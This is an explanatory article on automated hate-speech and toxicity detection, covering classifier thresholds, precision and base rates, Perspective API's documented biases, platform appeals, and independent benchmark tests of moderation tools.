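# Automated hate-speech and toxicity detection in content moderation: appeals, transparency and user trust

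## How platforms use classifiers to moderate speech

Content moderation is how an online platform enforces its rules, and the law, on what its users post. Meta's *How technology detects violations* puts the volume on Facebook and Instagram at billions of posts a day, far more than the company's thousands of reviewers could read, so software does most of the initial screening. For hate speech and abuse, the usual tool has been a classifier, a model that gives each post a score or a label for a category like these. When the score is high enough, the platform removes the post, shows it to fewer people or passes it to a human reviewer.

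Classifiers miss some abuse and flag some posts that break no rule. Much of the debate about them concerns how often these errors happen and what users can do after an automated system removes their post. That depends on whether users learn the reason for the removal, whether appeals are properly reviewed, and whether users have reason to trust the process.

### Hate speech and toxicity

Hate speech is speech that attacks people for a protected trait, such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Toxicity is a broader label for rude or abusive language likely to drive people out of a conversation, whoever its target is. The two overlap a good deal, but they come apart in quite ordinary posts. Here are three invented ones:

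- "You are an idiot and your lasagne recipe is garbage."
- "I wish them well, but people of that faith should not be teaching children."
- "A man on the bus called my sister a [slur] today. Nobody should have to hear that."

The lasagne comment is toxic but not hate speech, because cooks are not a protected group. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of 110 million messages from the social network Parler, gives sample scores from Detoxify, a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. A similar personal insult, which called a named person a liar and worse, scored 0.84, while a call to boycott Amazon scored 0.10.

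The comment about teachers would exclude a whole religious group from a profession, but it contains no rude words, so a model trained to detect rudeness has little to detect. Some datasets label this kind of comment "implicit hate". *SMARTER* (2025) reproduces the definition as coded or indirect language that disparages people for a protected characteristic.

The bus comment contains the most offensive word of the three but attacks nobody, so a system that judges comments by vocabulary alone will get it wrong. The Parler study counted any message containing a term from a list of slurs as hate speech. That shortcut is workable for 110 million messages, but it would classify the person reporting the abuse the same way as the man on the bus. To avoid this error, one of the definitions in *SMARTER* tells annotators to consider a word's context, not just its presence.

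Hate speech and toxicity have no agreed definitions. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) collects several definitions of hate speech, which differ enough that the same comment can qualify under one and not another. A 2012 research definition requires "abusive speech", which might exclude a discriminatory comment that is politely worded. The United Nations' definition would include that comment because it covers "pejorative or discriminatory language" about any identity factor. Definitions of toxicity also vary. Among the dataset definitions in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), one treats any profanity as offensive, and another, for video game chat, covers anything that spoils a player's reasonable enjoyment of the game. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) treats hate speech as one of three kinds of toxicity, alongside abusive language and sexual harassment. A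 toxicity score of 0.9 therefore means little without knowing which definition was used to label the training data.

### From score to appeal

Suppose the bus comment goes up on a large platform. A classifier trained on posts that people labelled by hand returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the comment is to be hate speech. On Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a review team.

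The enforcement system uses thresholds, which are scores above which the platform acts. In an example from training material by the TSPA, the professional association for people who write and enforce platform rules, the platform automatically removes anything that scores above 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review.

At 0.93, the bus comment waits for a reviewer. The wait may be long because Meta, for example, ranks its queue by severity and other factors. The reviewer can leave the comment up, remove it or take a milder step. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, describes classifiers that put a warning screen over graphic material, which users must click through to see it. At 0.995, the platform removes the comment before a reviewer sees it. Meta stated in 2023 that most of its removals were automatic, but that covers every kind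 of violation, and the TSPA lists hate speech among the policies that are harder to automate because so much depends on context.

If the score was 0.995, the commenter should now get a notice. European Union law requires one, with reasons and a way to appeal. The Oversight Board (2024), which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, argues that people deserve to know why a post was removed and whether a human or a machine decided. It also wants them to be able to add context that a first reading misses, such as satire, awareness-raising or condemnation, when they appeal. An appeal over the bus comment would rest entirely on condemnation, which the classifier failed to pick up from the text but the commenter can explain in one sentence.

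An internal appeal asks the platform to review its own decision. Platforms have tended to keep people involved in appeals because, according to the TSPA, appeals are a check on the automated system, and automating them makes serious problems more likely to go unnoticed. At Meta, human reviewers usually handle user appeals, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the *Financial Times*. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) makes a narrower formal commitment, that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta also promises an appeal when it removes a single post, but does not promise that a person will review it.

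### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier performs at a given threshold. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rule. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the system caught. Both depend on where the platform sets the threshold. Precision also depends on how rare hate speech is among all posts, which the platform does not control.

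If 10,000 of a million posts are hateful, a classifier with 80% recall flags 8,000 of them and misses 2,000. If it also flags just 1% of the 990,000 harmless posts, it produces 9,900 wrong flags. Only 8,000 of its 17,900 flags are then correct, a precision of about 45%. If the platform removed every flagged post, more than half of the removals would be wrongful.

In general, if *p* is the share of posts that are hateful (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, then

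precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The same classifier's precision changes with the share of posts that are hateful. In a forum where one post in ten is hateful, it would make 80,000 correct flags and 9,000 wrong ones, raising its precision to about 90%. Where one post in a thousand is hateful, it would make 800 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, for a precision of about 7%. Precision measured on a test set half full of hateful posts is therefore of very little use for predicting how the model would perform on a platform's ordinary traffic.

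The platform can raise its threshold. Suppose that at the stricter setting recall falls to 50% and the classifier flags only 0.1% of harmless posts:

| Per million posts, 10,000 of them hateful | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Hateful posts missed | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9,900 | 990 |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | about 45% | about 83% |
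| Accuracy (all posts judged correctly) | 98.8% | 99.4% |

The stricter setting avoids the wrongful removal of 8,910 harmless posts but leaves up 3,000 more hateful ones, where their targets can read them. Changing the threshold does not improve the model. It shifts the harm from people whose harmless posts are removed to people targeted by hateful ones, and the platform still has to judge whether three wrongful removals are worse than one attack left up.

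A platform can ease the trade-off between the two thresholds by using both. If it removes posts that clear the stricter threshold and queues those that clear only the looser one, it takes down 5,990 posts automatically and sends 11,910 to reviewers, who will find about one in four hateful. Reviewers have to be paid, which is why the TSPA mentions review capacity as one factor that can determine where a threshold is set.

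The bottom row of the table shows how accuracy can mislead. Both settings have very high accuracy, but a classifier that flagged nothing would score 99%, higher than the looser threshold, while catching no hate speech. Kayyali points out that a platform could tell a lawmaker its classifier is "99% accurate" and mean accuracy, precision or recall.

Platforms' own statistics can mislead in a similar way. Facebook (2021) reported that its systems, not users, had found over 97% of the hate speech it removed, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. This proactive rate excludes hate speech that nobody found, so a platform could have a 97% proactive rate even if its recall, the share of all hate speech that its systems find, were only 50%. Facebook conceded in the same post that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

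The errors also affect some users more than others. Text that discusses hate speech uses many of the same words as hate speech, so, as the TSPA notes, classifiers are more likely to misjudge posts by the groups that hate speech often targets. Meta has repeatedly cited an error rate of 10–20% for its automated systems, and Kayyali thinks it highly unlikely that even the lower figure applies equally to all users, since companies built these tools largely around users in the United States. Automated mistakes can also affect many users at once. In March 2021, a bug whose exact cause remains unknown led Twitter to suspend people for up to 12 hours for tweets containing the word "Memphis".

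### The shift to automation in 2020

Platforms had used automatic tools for years before the pandemic, mostly to filter spam and blacklisted words or to match uploads against known illegal images. From 2017 Facebook also used machine learning to find extremist material, though it was quite cautious about this in public. For harder judgements, platforms usually had software flag content for human moderators to decide on.

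In March 2020 the companies sent their reviewers home. YouTube announced that its automated systems would temporarily start removing some content without human review. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube's later account, explains how the company chose its threshold for removal. With few reviewers, it could remove only what they could check and leave more harmful videos up, or remove more videos automatically, including some that broke no rule. It chose to remove more. Removals more than doubled in a quarter, and those for suspected violent extremism or danger to children more than tripled. To reduce the effect on uploaders, YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against an account, for videos that no person had reviewed.

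Appeals uncover some wrongful removals. YouTube reinstated the video in 50% of appeals that quarter, up from 25% in the quarter before. That rate covers only the decisions people appealed, which were fewer than 3% of removals, so reversals came to under 1.5% of everything YouTube took down. The true share of wrongful removals could be well above 1.5%, because nobody reviewed the other 97% on appeal, or well below 50%, because people who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't.

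Facebook also acted on more hate speech in the second quarter of 2020. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020) reported that the company acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech between April and June, up from 9.6 million in the previous quarter, and attributed the increase to improved and expanded automation in English, Spanish, Arabic and other languages. Facebook could not always offer appeals during those months, which weakened one of the few outside signals of error as removals rose sharply.

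In April 2020, York and McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable* that crisis measures tend to outlive the crisis. They asked platforms to commit publicly to restoring human review. Six years later, in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) called automation a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech. They grant that it can spare moderators some of the material that damages their mental health.

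Large language models (LLMs), general text models that can judge a post against a written policy, are now also taking over human reviewers' remaining work. By June 2026 they had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, with a goal of 90% or more for some categories of violation by the end of the year, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Meta told that newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Catching more violations is a gain in recall, but the error figure combines wrongful removals with misses, so precision remains unknown. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations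 to users, and risks, including bias, invented facts and trouble with sarcasm and coded language.

### Trust, fairness, legitimacy and acceptance

Whether users will put up with all this is a separate matter from whether the classifiers are accurate, and researchers have studied it mostly through surveys. Those surveys measure at least four attitudes, which readers (and sometimes the studies) run together:

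- Trust is a user's willingness to rely on the moderation system in future, knowing that it could let her down.
- Perceived fairness is her belief that the system treats people impartially.
- Perceived legitimacy is her belief that whoever decides has the right to decide, and does so by a fair process.
- Acceptance of one decision is her willingness to go along with a particular outcome.

Someone can hold any of these without the others. The woman who wrote the bus comment might accept its removal because she can't be bothered to fight, yet still think the system is unfair and useless. Legitimacy matters most when people dislike the result. Political scientists point to *Bush v. Gore*, the ruling that decided the 2000 US presidential election. The losing side obeyed it, and the Supreme Court's standing suffered little lasting damage.

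Researchers use the terms "trust" and "fairness" loosely. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a methodological review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, many of which defined trust incompletely or not at all. Definitions of fairness also varied.

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 US Facebook users contentious posts with invented moderation decisions. They attributed each decision at random to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. When asked afterwards about impartiality and trustworthiness separately, 51% of participants named the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, but only 30% named it as the most trustworthy and 34% as the least. Many participants evidently thought the algorithm would be impartial but still did not want to rely on it.

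When participants rated one decision at a time, though, satisfaction with the outcome, trust, fairness and two questions about authority correlated so strongly that Pan and colleagues added them into a single legitimacy score. Agreement with the decision raised that score most, and mattered more than who had supposedly made it. Part of this effect arises because satisfaction with the outcome is one of the score's five components, but the researchers found a consistent pattern when they analysed each component separately.

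## Perspective API, a toxicity score used across the web

Perspective API is a toxicity classifier that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered as a free online service since 2017. A website sends it the text of a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. According to the trade site OODA Loop, Facebook and YouTube were already building classifiers for their own use, but any publisher or forum could use Perspective. In June 2017 the *New York Times* said it would use the tool to open most of its articles to comments by the end of the year. In 2021 Perspective was handling roughly 500 million requests a day. The service ends on 31 December 2026.

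Researchers could query Perspective, and Jigsaw published much of the model's training data, so researchers know far more about Perspective's errors than about those of classifiers that platforms keep private. The private classifiers may well have the same faults or worse.

### From ratings to a score

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. Crowd workers applied this definition by marking each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic" (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*). The early comments came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Jigsaw also released a related dataset on personal attacks, which has 100,000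 of these comments with ten ratings each. A later dataset has about 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017.

Jigsaw collected several ratings per comment because people disagree about what is rude. Suppose ten people rate the earlier comment about keeping a religious group out of teaching, and six call it toxic. If the training target is the share of raters who said "toxic", the comment gets 0.6, whereas a majority vote would label it toxic and ignore the other four ratings. A model trained on these shares learns to predict them for unrated comments, so a score of 0.6 means that about six in ten readers would probably call the comment toxic.

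The score estimates how likely people are to see a comment as toxic, not how bad the comment is. The insult about the lasagne recipe might score 0.95 because nearly everyone would find it rude, while the comment about teachers scores 0.6 because some raters see nothing wrong with it, even though it could easily do more harm. Perspective has separate scores for severe toxicity, threats, insults, profanity and attacks on identity, but each of these is also a probability. A threat score of 0.9 means that the text very probably reads as a threat, whether it threatens a slap or a murder.

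Even "six readers in ten" is only approximate, because Jigsaw normalised its scores to an artificial balance of toxic and harmless comments, so they track raters' actual agreement less closely. The proportion also depends on which ten people rate the comment. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their own beliefs. The more strongly participants endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). In a pilot comparison on a larger set of posts, Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated slightly more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it justifies little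 more than a closer look at Jigsaw's raters. Jigsaw did not document who rated the comments used to build the models in service.

### Warnings, queues and thresholds

Sites and tools used the score when people wrote, moderated and read comments. Some software showed it to authors while they typed, so they could reword a comment before posting. The *New York Times* used it in a moderation tool that supported human reviewers. Jigsaw also made Tune, an experimental browser extension that let readers choose how much toxicity to see on YouTube, Reddit and other sites.

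The Coral Project, which makes comment software for news sites, had a plugin that warned authors when their comments scored above the site's threshold, and rejected those comments. The threshold was 0.8 unless the site changed it. If Perspective took longer than 300 milliseconds to respond, the software skipped the toxicity check. Discourse, a popular forum program, had a plugin with one threshold for warning authors and another for flagging posts to moderators.

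A site with very few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A large publisher could have people read every comment and spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is least certain. Either site would do best to have moderators judge a sample of its own past comments and count the mistakes at several thresholds, because precision depends on how common abuse is on the site. A default of 0.8 spares an administrator that work, but a gardening forum and a politics forum may then use the same threshold without anyone having considered whether it suits both.

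### Why harmless comments about gay people scored high

Early versions of the model gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw (2017) traced the problem to the training data. Their dataset contained 127,820 Wikipedia comments with human labels, and "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

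Those two figures give a rough idea of what the model had to learn from. If *T* is the share of all comments that are toxic, then

share of comments with the word that are toxic = *T* × (share of toxic comments with the word) / (share of all comments with the word).

In the team's test sample, which came from the same source, *T* was 9.6%. For "gay" the result is 0.096 × 0.03 / 0.005, or about 58%. The same calculation for other words gives:

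| Word | In toxic comments | In all comments | Implied share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | about 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | about 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | about 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | about 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | about 12% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | about 6% |

The problem would remain even if every label on these comments were correct, because people on the talk pages often used "gay" as an insult and seldom mentioned being gay in passing. The model therefore had few harmless uses of the word to learn from. Giving a high score for the word alone was a reasonable guess on that data, but it was wrong when a gay man was introducing himself.

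To correct this, the team added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the overrepresented words. They assumed that encyclopedia text is rarely abusive, and a check of 1,000 found 99.5% harmless. They also matched the additions by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. For a control model, they added 4,620 random passages instead, to check whether more text of any kind would help.

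To test the models, they put identity words into sentence templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", making 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each word, they took the difference between its false-positive rate and the rate for all the sentences, then added up the differences. A total of zero would mean that the model was equally likely to wrongly flag harmless sentences whichever group they mentioned. With the fix, the total fell from 74.13 to 52.94, a drop of 29%, while for the control it rose to 77.72. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. However, most of the gap remained, and the fix could only help with words on the list.

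Borkan and colleagues, also at Jigsaw, later compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which included this kind of correction. One of their measures is the chance that a harmless comment mentioning a group scores lower than a toxic comment that does not mention it. A perfect model would get 1, and random scoring would get 0.5. On template sentences, the first model got 0.43 for "homosexual", worse than chance, and the sixth got 0.91. The figure for "gay" rose from 0.57 to 0.84.

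The correction worked less well on real comments. In the Civil Comments data, the sixth model did better than the first for most groups on comments under 100 characters, which the correction had mainly targeted. Across comments of all lengths, results changed much less, though the first model had also been less biased there. Results for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve even among the short ones, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups.

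Outsiders kept finding similar gaps. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports a score of 32% for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3% for the same sentence with "a French man". Both scores are well below Coral's default threshold of 0.8. But 0.32 is inside the 0.3–0.7 band that a large publisher might single out for scrutiny, so a moderator could check only the Black woman's comment.

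Dixon and colleagues point out that the effect of such a gap depends on what the site does with the score. If a site deletes everything above a threshold, people who write about being gay have more of their comments deleted. If it reviews every comment before publication and starts with the highest scores, their comments appear sooner than other people's. If it reviews comments in order but publishes them in one batch, the bias may make no difference to authors.

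Hiding identity words from the model would remove this particular bias, and researchers at Google have tried it. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) call this approach "blindness". *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, their paper, starts from a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight". Blindness has an obvious drawback for detecting hate speech, because the group under attack is often what makes a sentence hateful.

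### Why African American English scored high

African American English is a set of dialects spoken by many, but not all, Black Americans and by some other people. Here the error came from the labels. Crowd workers marked ordinary phrases in these dialects as offensive, and the models learned to do the same. Adding more comments labelled the same way would only have reinforced the error.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on each of two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. Software estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. One classifier flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The other classifier's false-positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

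The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. The numbers are consistent only if at most about 12% of those tweets had a label other than "offensive". Raters had marked the rest offensive, so a classifier could agree with them almost all the time while mislabeling nearly half of the others. A company could quote that accuracy figure as evidence that its system treated Black users well.

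Perspective had the same tendency. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, though the two mean much the same to speakers of the dialect. Coral's default setting would have rejected the second. In December 2018 Sap, Card and colleagues also ran Perspective on the tweets in their two labelled collections. Its scores rose with the estimated likelihood that a tweet was in African American English, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.45. In two broader samples of tweets, the scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with dialect in one and 0.04 with users' self-reported race in the other. The labelled collections were gathered to be rich in abuse, so they probably exaggerate how often dialect changed the score of an everyday post, though this doesn't reduce the effect of a phrase like "his ass" when it does appear.

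*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets, so the bias is unlikely to come from one careless group of raters.

Sap, Card and colleagues changed the instructions for new raters of 1,351 tweets. They told some raters the likely dialect or the author's likely race, with a reminder that some words are harmless within a community. With either kind of information, the average answer to whether an African American English tweet could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44, on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). When raters were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, only the information about race clearly lowered the average, from 0.33 to 0.25. Some raters, about three-quarters of whom were white, may have wanted not to seem prejudiced. Still,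 raters labeled the same words differently when they knew something about the speaker, which Perspective could not take into account because it received only the text.

Hiring more Black raters may not fix this. In the later study of annotators' beliefs, Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. Political conservatism and traditional values weakly predicted higher ratings in the larger set of posts.

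Scores also varied between languages. Nogara et al. (2023) compared Twitter conversations and random Wikipedia summaries and found that German text scored consistently higher than text in the other languages tested, regardless of topic. Wikipedia summaries are unlikely to be more abusive in German, so the difference probably reflects an error in the scoring. In Hindi, one abusive word scored only 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A multilingual site that used a single threshold would have been strict with German users and lenient with people who swore in Hindi.

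### Updates without notice

Jigsaw retrained its models to correct weaknesses, including the biases above. Each correction also changed the scores of comments unrelated to the fault. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web that researchers had scored with Perspective before September 2020. Those researchers had split each sentence in two and used the first half as a prompt to test whether a language model would continue it with something toxic.

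The number of prompts that scored above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts dropped below that score, while only 232 rose above it. The number of full sentences scoring in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228. Neither the texts nor the published definition of toxicity had changed. A site that kept its threshold at 0.8 throughout those years may well have become more permissive without anyone there deciding that it should, though web sentences are not a sample of any site's comments.

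Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not notify users of every one, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain some of the largest changes. Users also had no version number to cite. Researchers therefore could not compare old and new results fairly. HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models, included toxicity scores from different dates. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same saved outputs, the toxicity figures of 13 models changed and 24 models moved in the ranking, including one OpenAI model that rose from 35th to 23rd place.

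By 2026 at least 241 research papers had used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for comparing other classifiers, 61 used it to grade language models, 50 used it to measure online behaviour for social science, 29 used it to filter training text, and 18 examined the tool itself. Some researchers used Perspective at several of these stages, which hid its mistakes. If it wrongly flags African American English, filtering removes that dialect from the text a language model learns from. When Perspective then grades the finished model, the grade does not reveal this loss, and a model that had learned the same bias could even get a better grade because of it.

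### The closure

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision to shut down Perspective to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. The company stopped taking new usage requests in February 2026 and does not directly help users move to another service. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the forum software's support site, staff point administrators to language models, which can follow instructions specific to each community. One administrator replied that a Google language model had not been good enough for his forum and that Perspective was effectively the only toxicity tool he had.

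To preserve what they could of Perspective in its final year, researchers scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and published the scores. They recorded the date of each query in place of the missing version number. The scores alone cannot explain why Perspective rated texts as it did, so the team asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the instructions it gave to annotators. Without them, outsiders cannot establish whether Perspective's dialect bias came from who the raters were, what Jigsaw told them, or which comments they rated. Some of Perspective's tendencies will persist after it closes, because Detoxify, the open classifier that scored the Parler messages, was trained on comments that Jigsaw had published.

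### Contesting a score

Suppose a news site rejects the comment "I saw his ass yesterday" because it scored 0.95 against a threshold of 0.8. The commenter could appeal by saying that she meant no offence and that nobody she knows would take any. Both claims may be true, but neither affects the score, which predicts how Jigsaw's raters would have marked the sentence. They might well have marked it toxic. Her real objection is that the raters are poor judges of her English, and the site's moderators can neither correct the ratings nor find out who gave them.

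A moderator can still read the comment and publish it. That is a good remedy for a single comment, and it lets the moderator consider context that Perspective lacked, such as who was speaking, to whom, and after what. Research listed by Jigsaw found that seeing the preceding comment changed a significant share of human toxicity ratings, but that giving classifiers the same context did not improve their performance. The moderator's decision does not affect how the author's next comment is scored, because it will go through the same model with the same threshold.

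The threshold is easier to challenge than the score, because the site chose or at least accepted it. A user can reasonably ask why the threshold is 0.8, how many harmless comments it blocks, and whether anyone has checked. Those questions will get her further than arguing that her own comment deserved a lower score. Perspective could also score each sentence of a longer comment separately, which would show her which sentences scored high but not why.

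Discrimination is the hardest complaint to prove. She could swap words and compare the results, as AlgorithmWatch did, but only on the current model. If Jigsaw had updated the model since the rejection, she could not reproduce the original score, and from January 2027 she will not be able to run the comparison at all.

Where the software only warns users before they post, there may be no decision to appeal. The woman reporting abuse on the bus could lower her score by deleting the quoted slur and publish a vaguer account of what the man said to her sister, or she could give up on posting. In either case, the site would have no removal to record, so her experience would not be counted in any reversal rate.

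## Independent tests of hate-speech classifiers and language models

Anyone who can send text to a classifier can test it by collecting posts, having people label them and counting how often the classifier's results differ from those labels. The result depends heavily on which posts the tester chooses. Perspective has scored 95% on one set of English texts and 10% on another, on the same measure.

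### HateCheck and its short sentences

Researchers used to test a hate-speech model mostly on posts held back from the dataset used to train it. A model could do well by learning that dataset's quirks, and a single accuracy figure revealed little about its errors. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) instead wrote 3,728 short sentences for *HateCheck* and sorted them into 29 tests, each covering one skill. They chose the skills by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the tests use hateful sentences, and eleven use harmless ones that closely resemble them.

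They tried two research models built on BERT, an early language model, and two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja. Some of the results, as the share of sentences each model judged correctly:

| Skill | Example | BERT models | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | "I hate [group]." | 89%, 91% | 99% | 8% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | 13%, 12% | 4% | 96% |
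| Reclaimed slurs | A slur that members of the group use with pride | 40%, 33% | 28% | 19% |
| Counter-speech | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 27%, 33% | 16% | 80% |
| Neutral mention | "I live with two [group]." | 21%, 59% | 84% | 100% |

SiftNinja did well on most of the harmless sentences because it flagged so little. The other three models detected open hatred but misclassified most sentences that used similar words to say the opposite. The comment about the man on the bus is counter-speech of the kind in the fourth row, which Perspective classified correctly about one time in six.

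These scores are now out of date. They also never measured how often such mistakes would happen on a real platform, because HateCheck's sentences are short and unambiguous, and 69% of them are hateful.

### An ordinary day on Twitter

Hateful posts are rare, and no system that researchers have tested on a representative sample of real posts can reliably identify them. In the largest such test, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from 21 September 2022 and had three native speakers label each one under Twitter's policy at the time. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

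The team tested Perspective, the most popular free classifiers and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. None of the classifiers had a threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets only by flagging a great many harmless ones. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but part of the difficulty is in the task, since even the annotators agreed only moderately (0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

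The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. If 2,900 of a million tweets were hateful, reviewers who read the top 32,000 would find about 1,450 of them, or one in every 22 tweets they read. The ranking saves reviewers a great deal of work, but it would not justify removing all 32,000 tweets automatically.

Whether human review helps depends on staffing. In a simulation with the number of moderators Twitter had reported, review prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Both estimates assume that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears, but about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later, and those no longer online include tweets that users deleted themselves.

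The project's first round showed that earlier scores were much higher because of the data used to test the models. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 240,000 ordinary tweets from the same day, then tested the same models on those tweets, on existing academic datasets, and on HateCheck and its translations. They used average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the share of posts that are hateful. The models averaged 87.2% on HateCheck and its translations, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the ordinary tweets.

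Much of that drop occurs because hateful text is far rarer in HateDay than in HateCheck. A random ranking would score about 69% on the English HateCheck sentences but under 1% on the HateDay tweets, of which 0.7% were hateful. The models' 9.4% is therefore more than ten times better than chance, but still far too low for automatic removal.

The content of the tweets also affected the results. Nearly a third of the 50 top-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive without attacking a group. Others mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. In one, a user asked which political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Academic datasets also contained little hatred of political groups, although it made up as much as 66% of the hate in the German sample. HateDay counted attacks on political groups as hate speech, whereas the 2026 study used Twitter's list of protected groups. This difference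 probably explains some of the fall in prevalence from 0.7% to 0.29%.

### Five commercial services

Small platforms often buy moderation from a larger company. Between March and August 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five such services. They drew on four datasets, including Civil Comments, where the abuse is mostly explicit, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults:

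| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | Social Bias: harmless flagged | Social Bias: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

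All five missed a larger share of implied hate than of explicit hate. Perspective's false alarm rate of 3.3% is the lowest in the table, though it may have had an advantage because its developer, Jigsaw, published the Civil Comments data. Even that rate would be too high on Twitter. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, the precision formula gives about 7%, so about 14 of every 15 flagged posts would not be hateful.

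To look for bias, the researchers changed only the word for a group and compared scores. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with a majority-group word, years after Jigsaw had published a correction for that fault. OpenAI's service showed the least bias of this kind. Google's service had the worst single result, flagging 385 of 400 partly machine-written sentences about Jewish people when only half were toxic.

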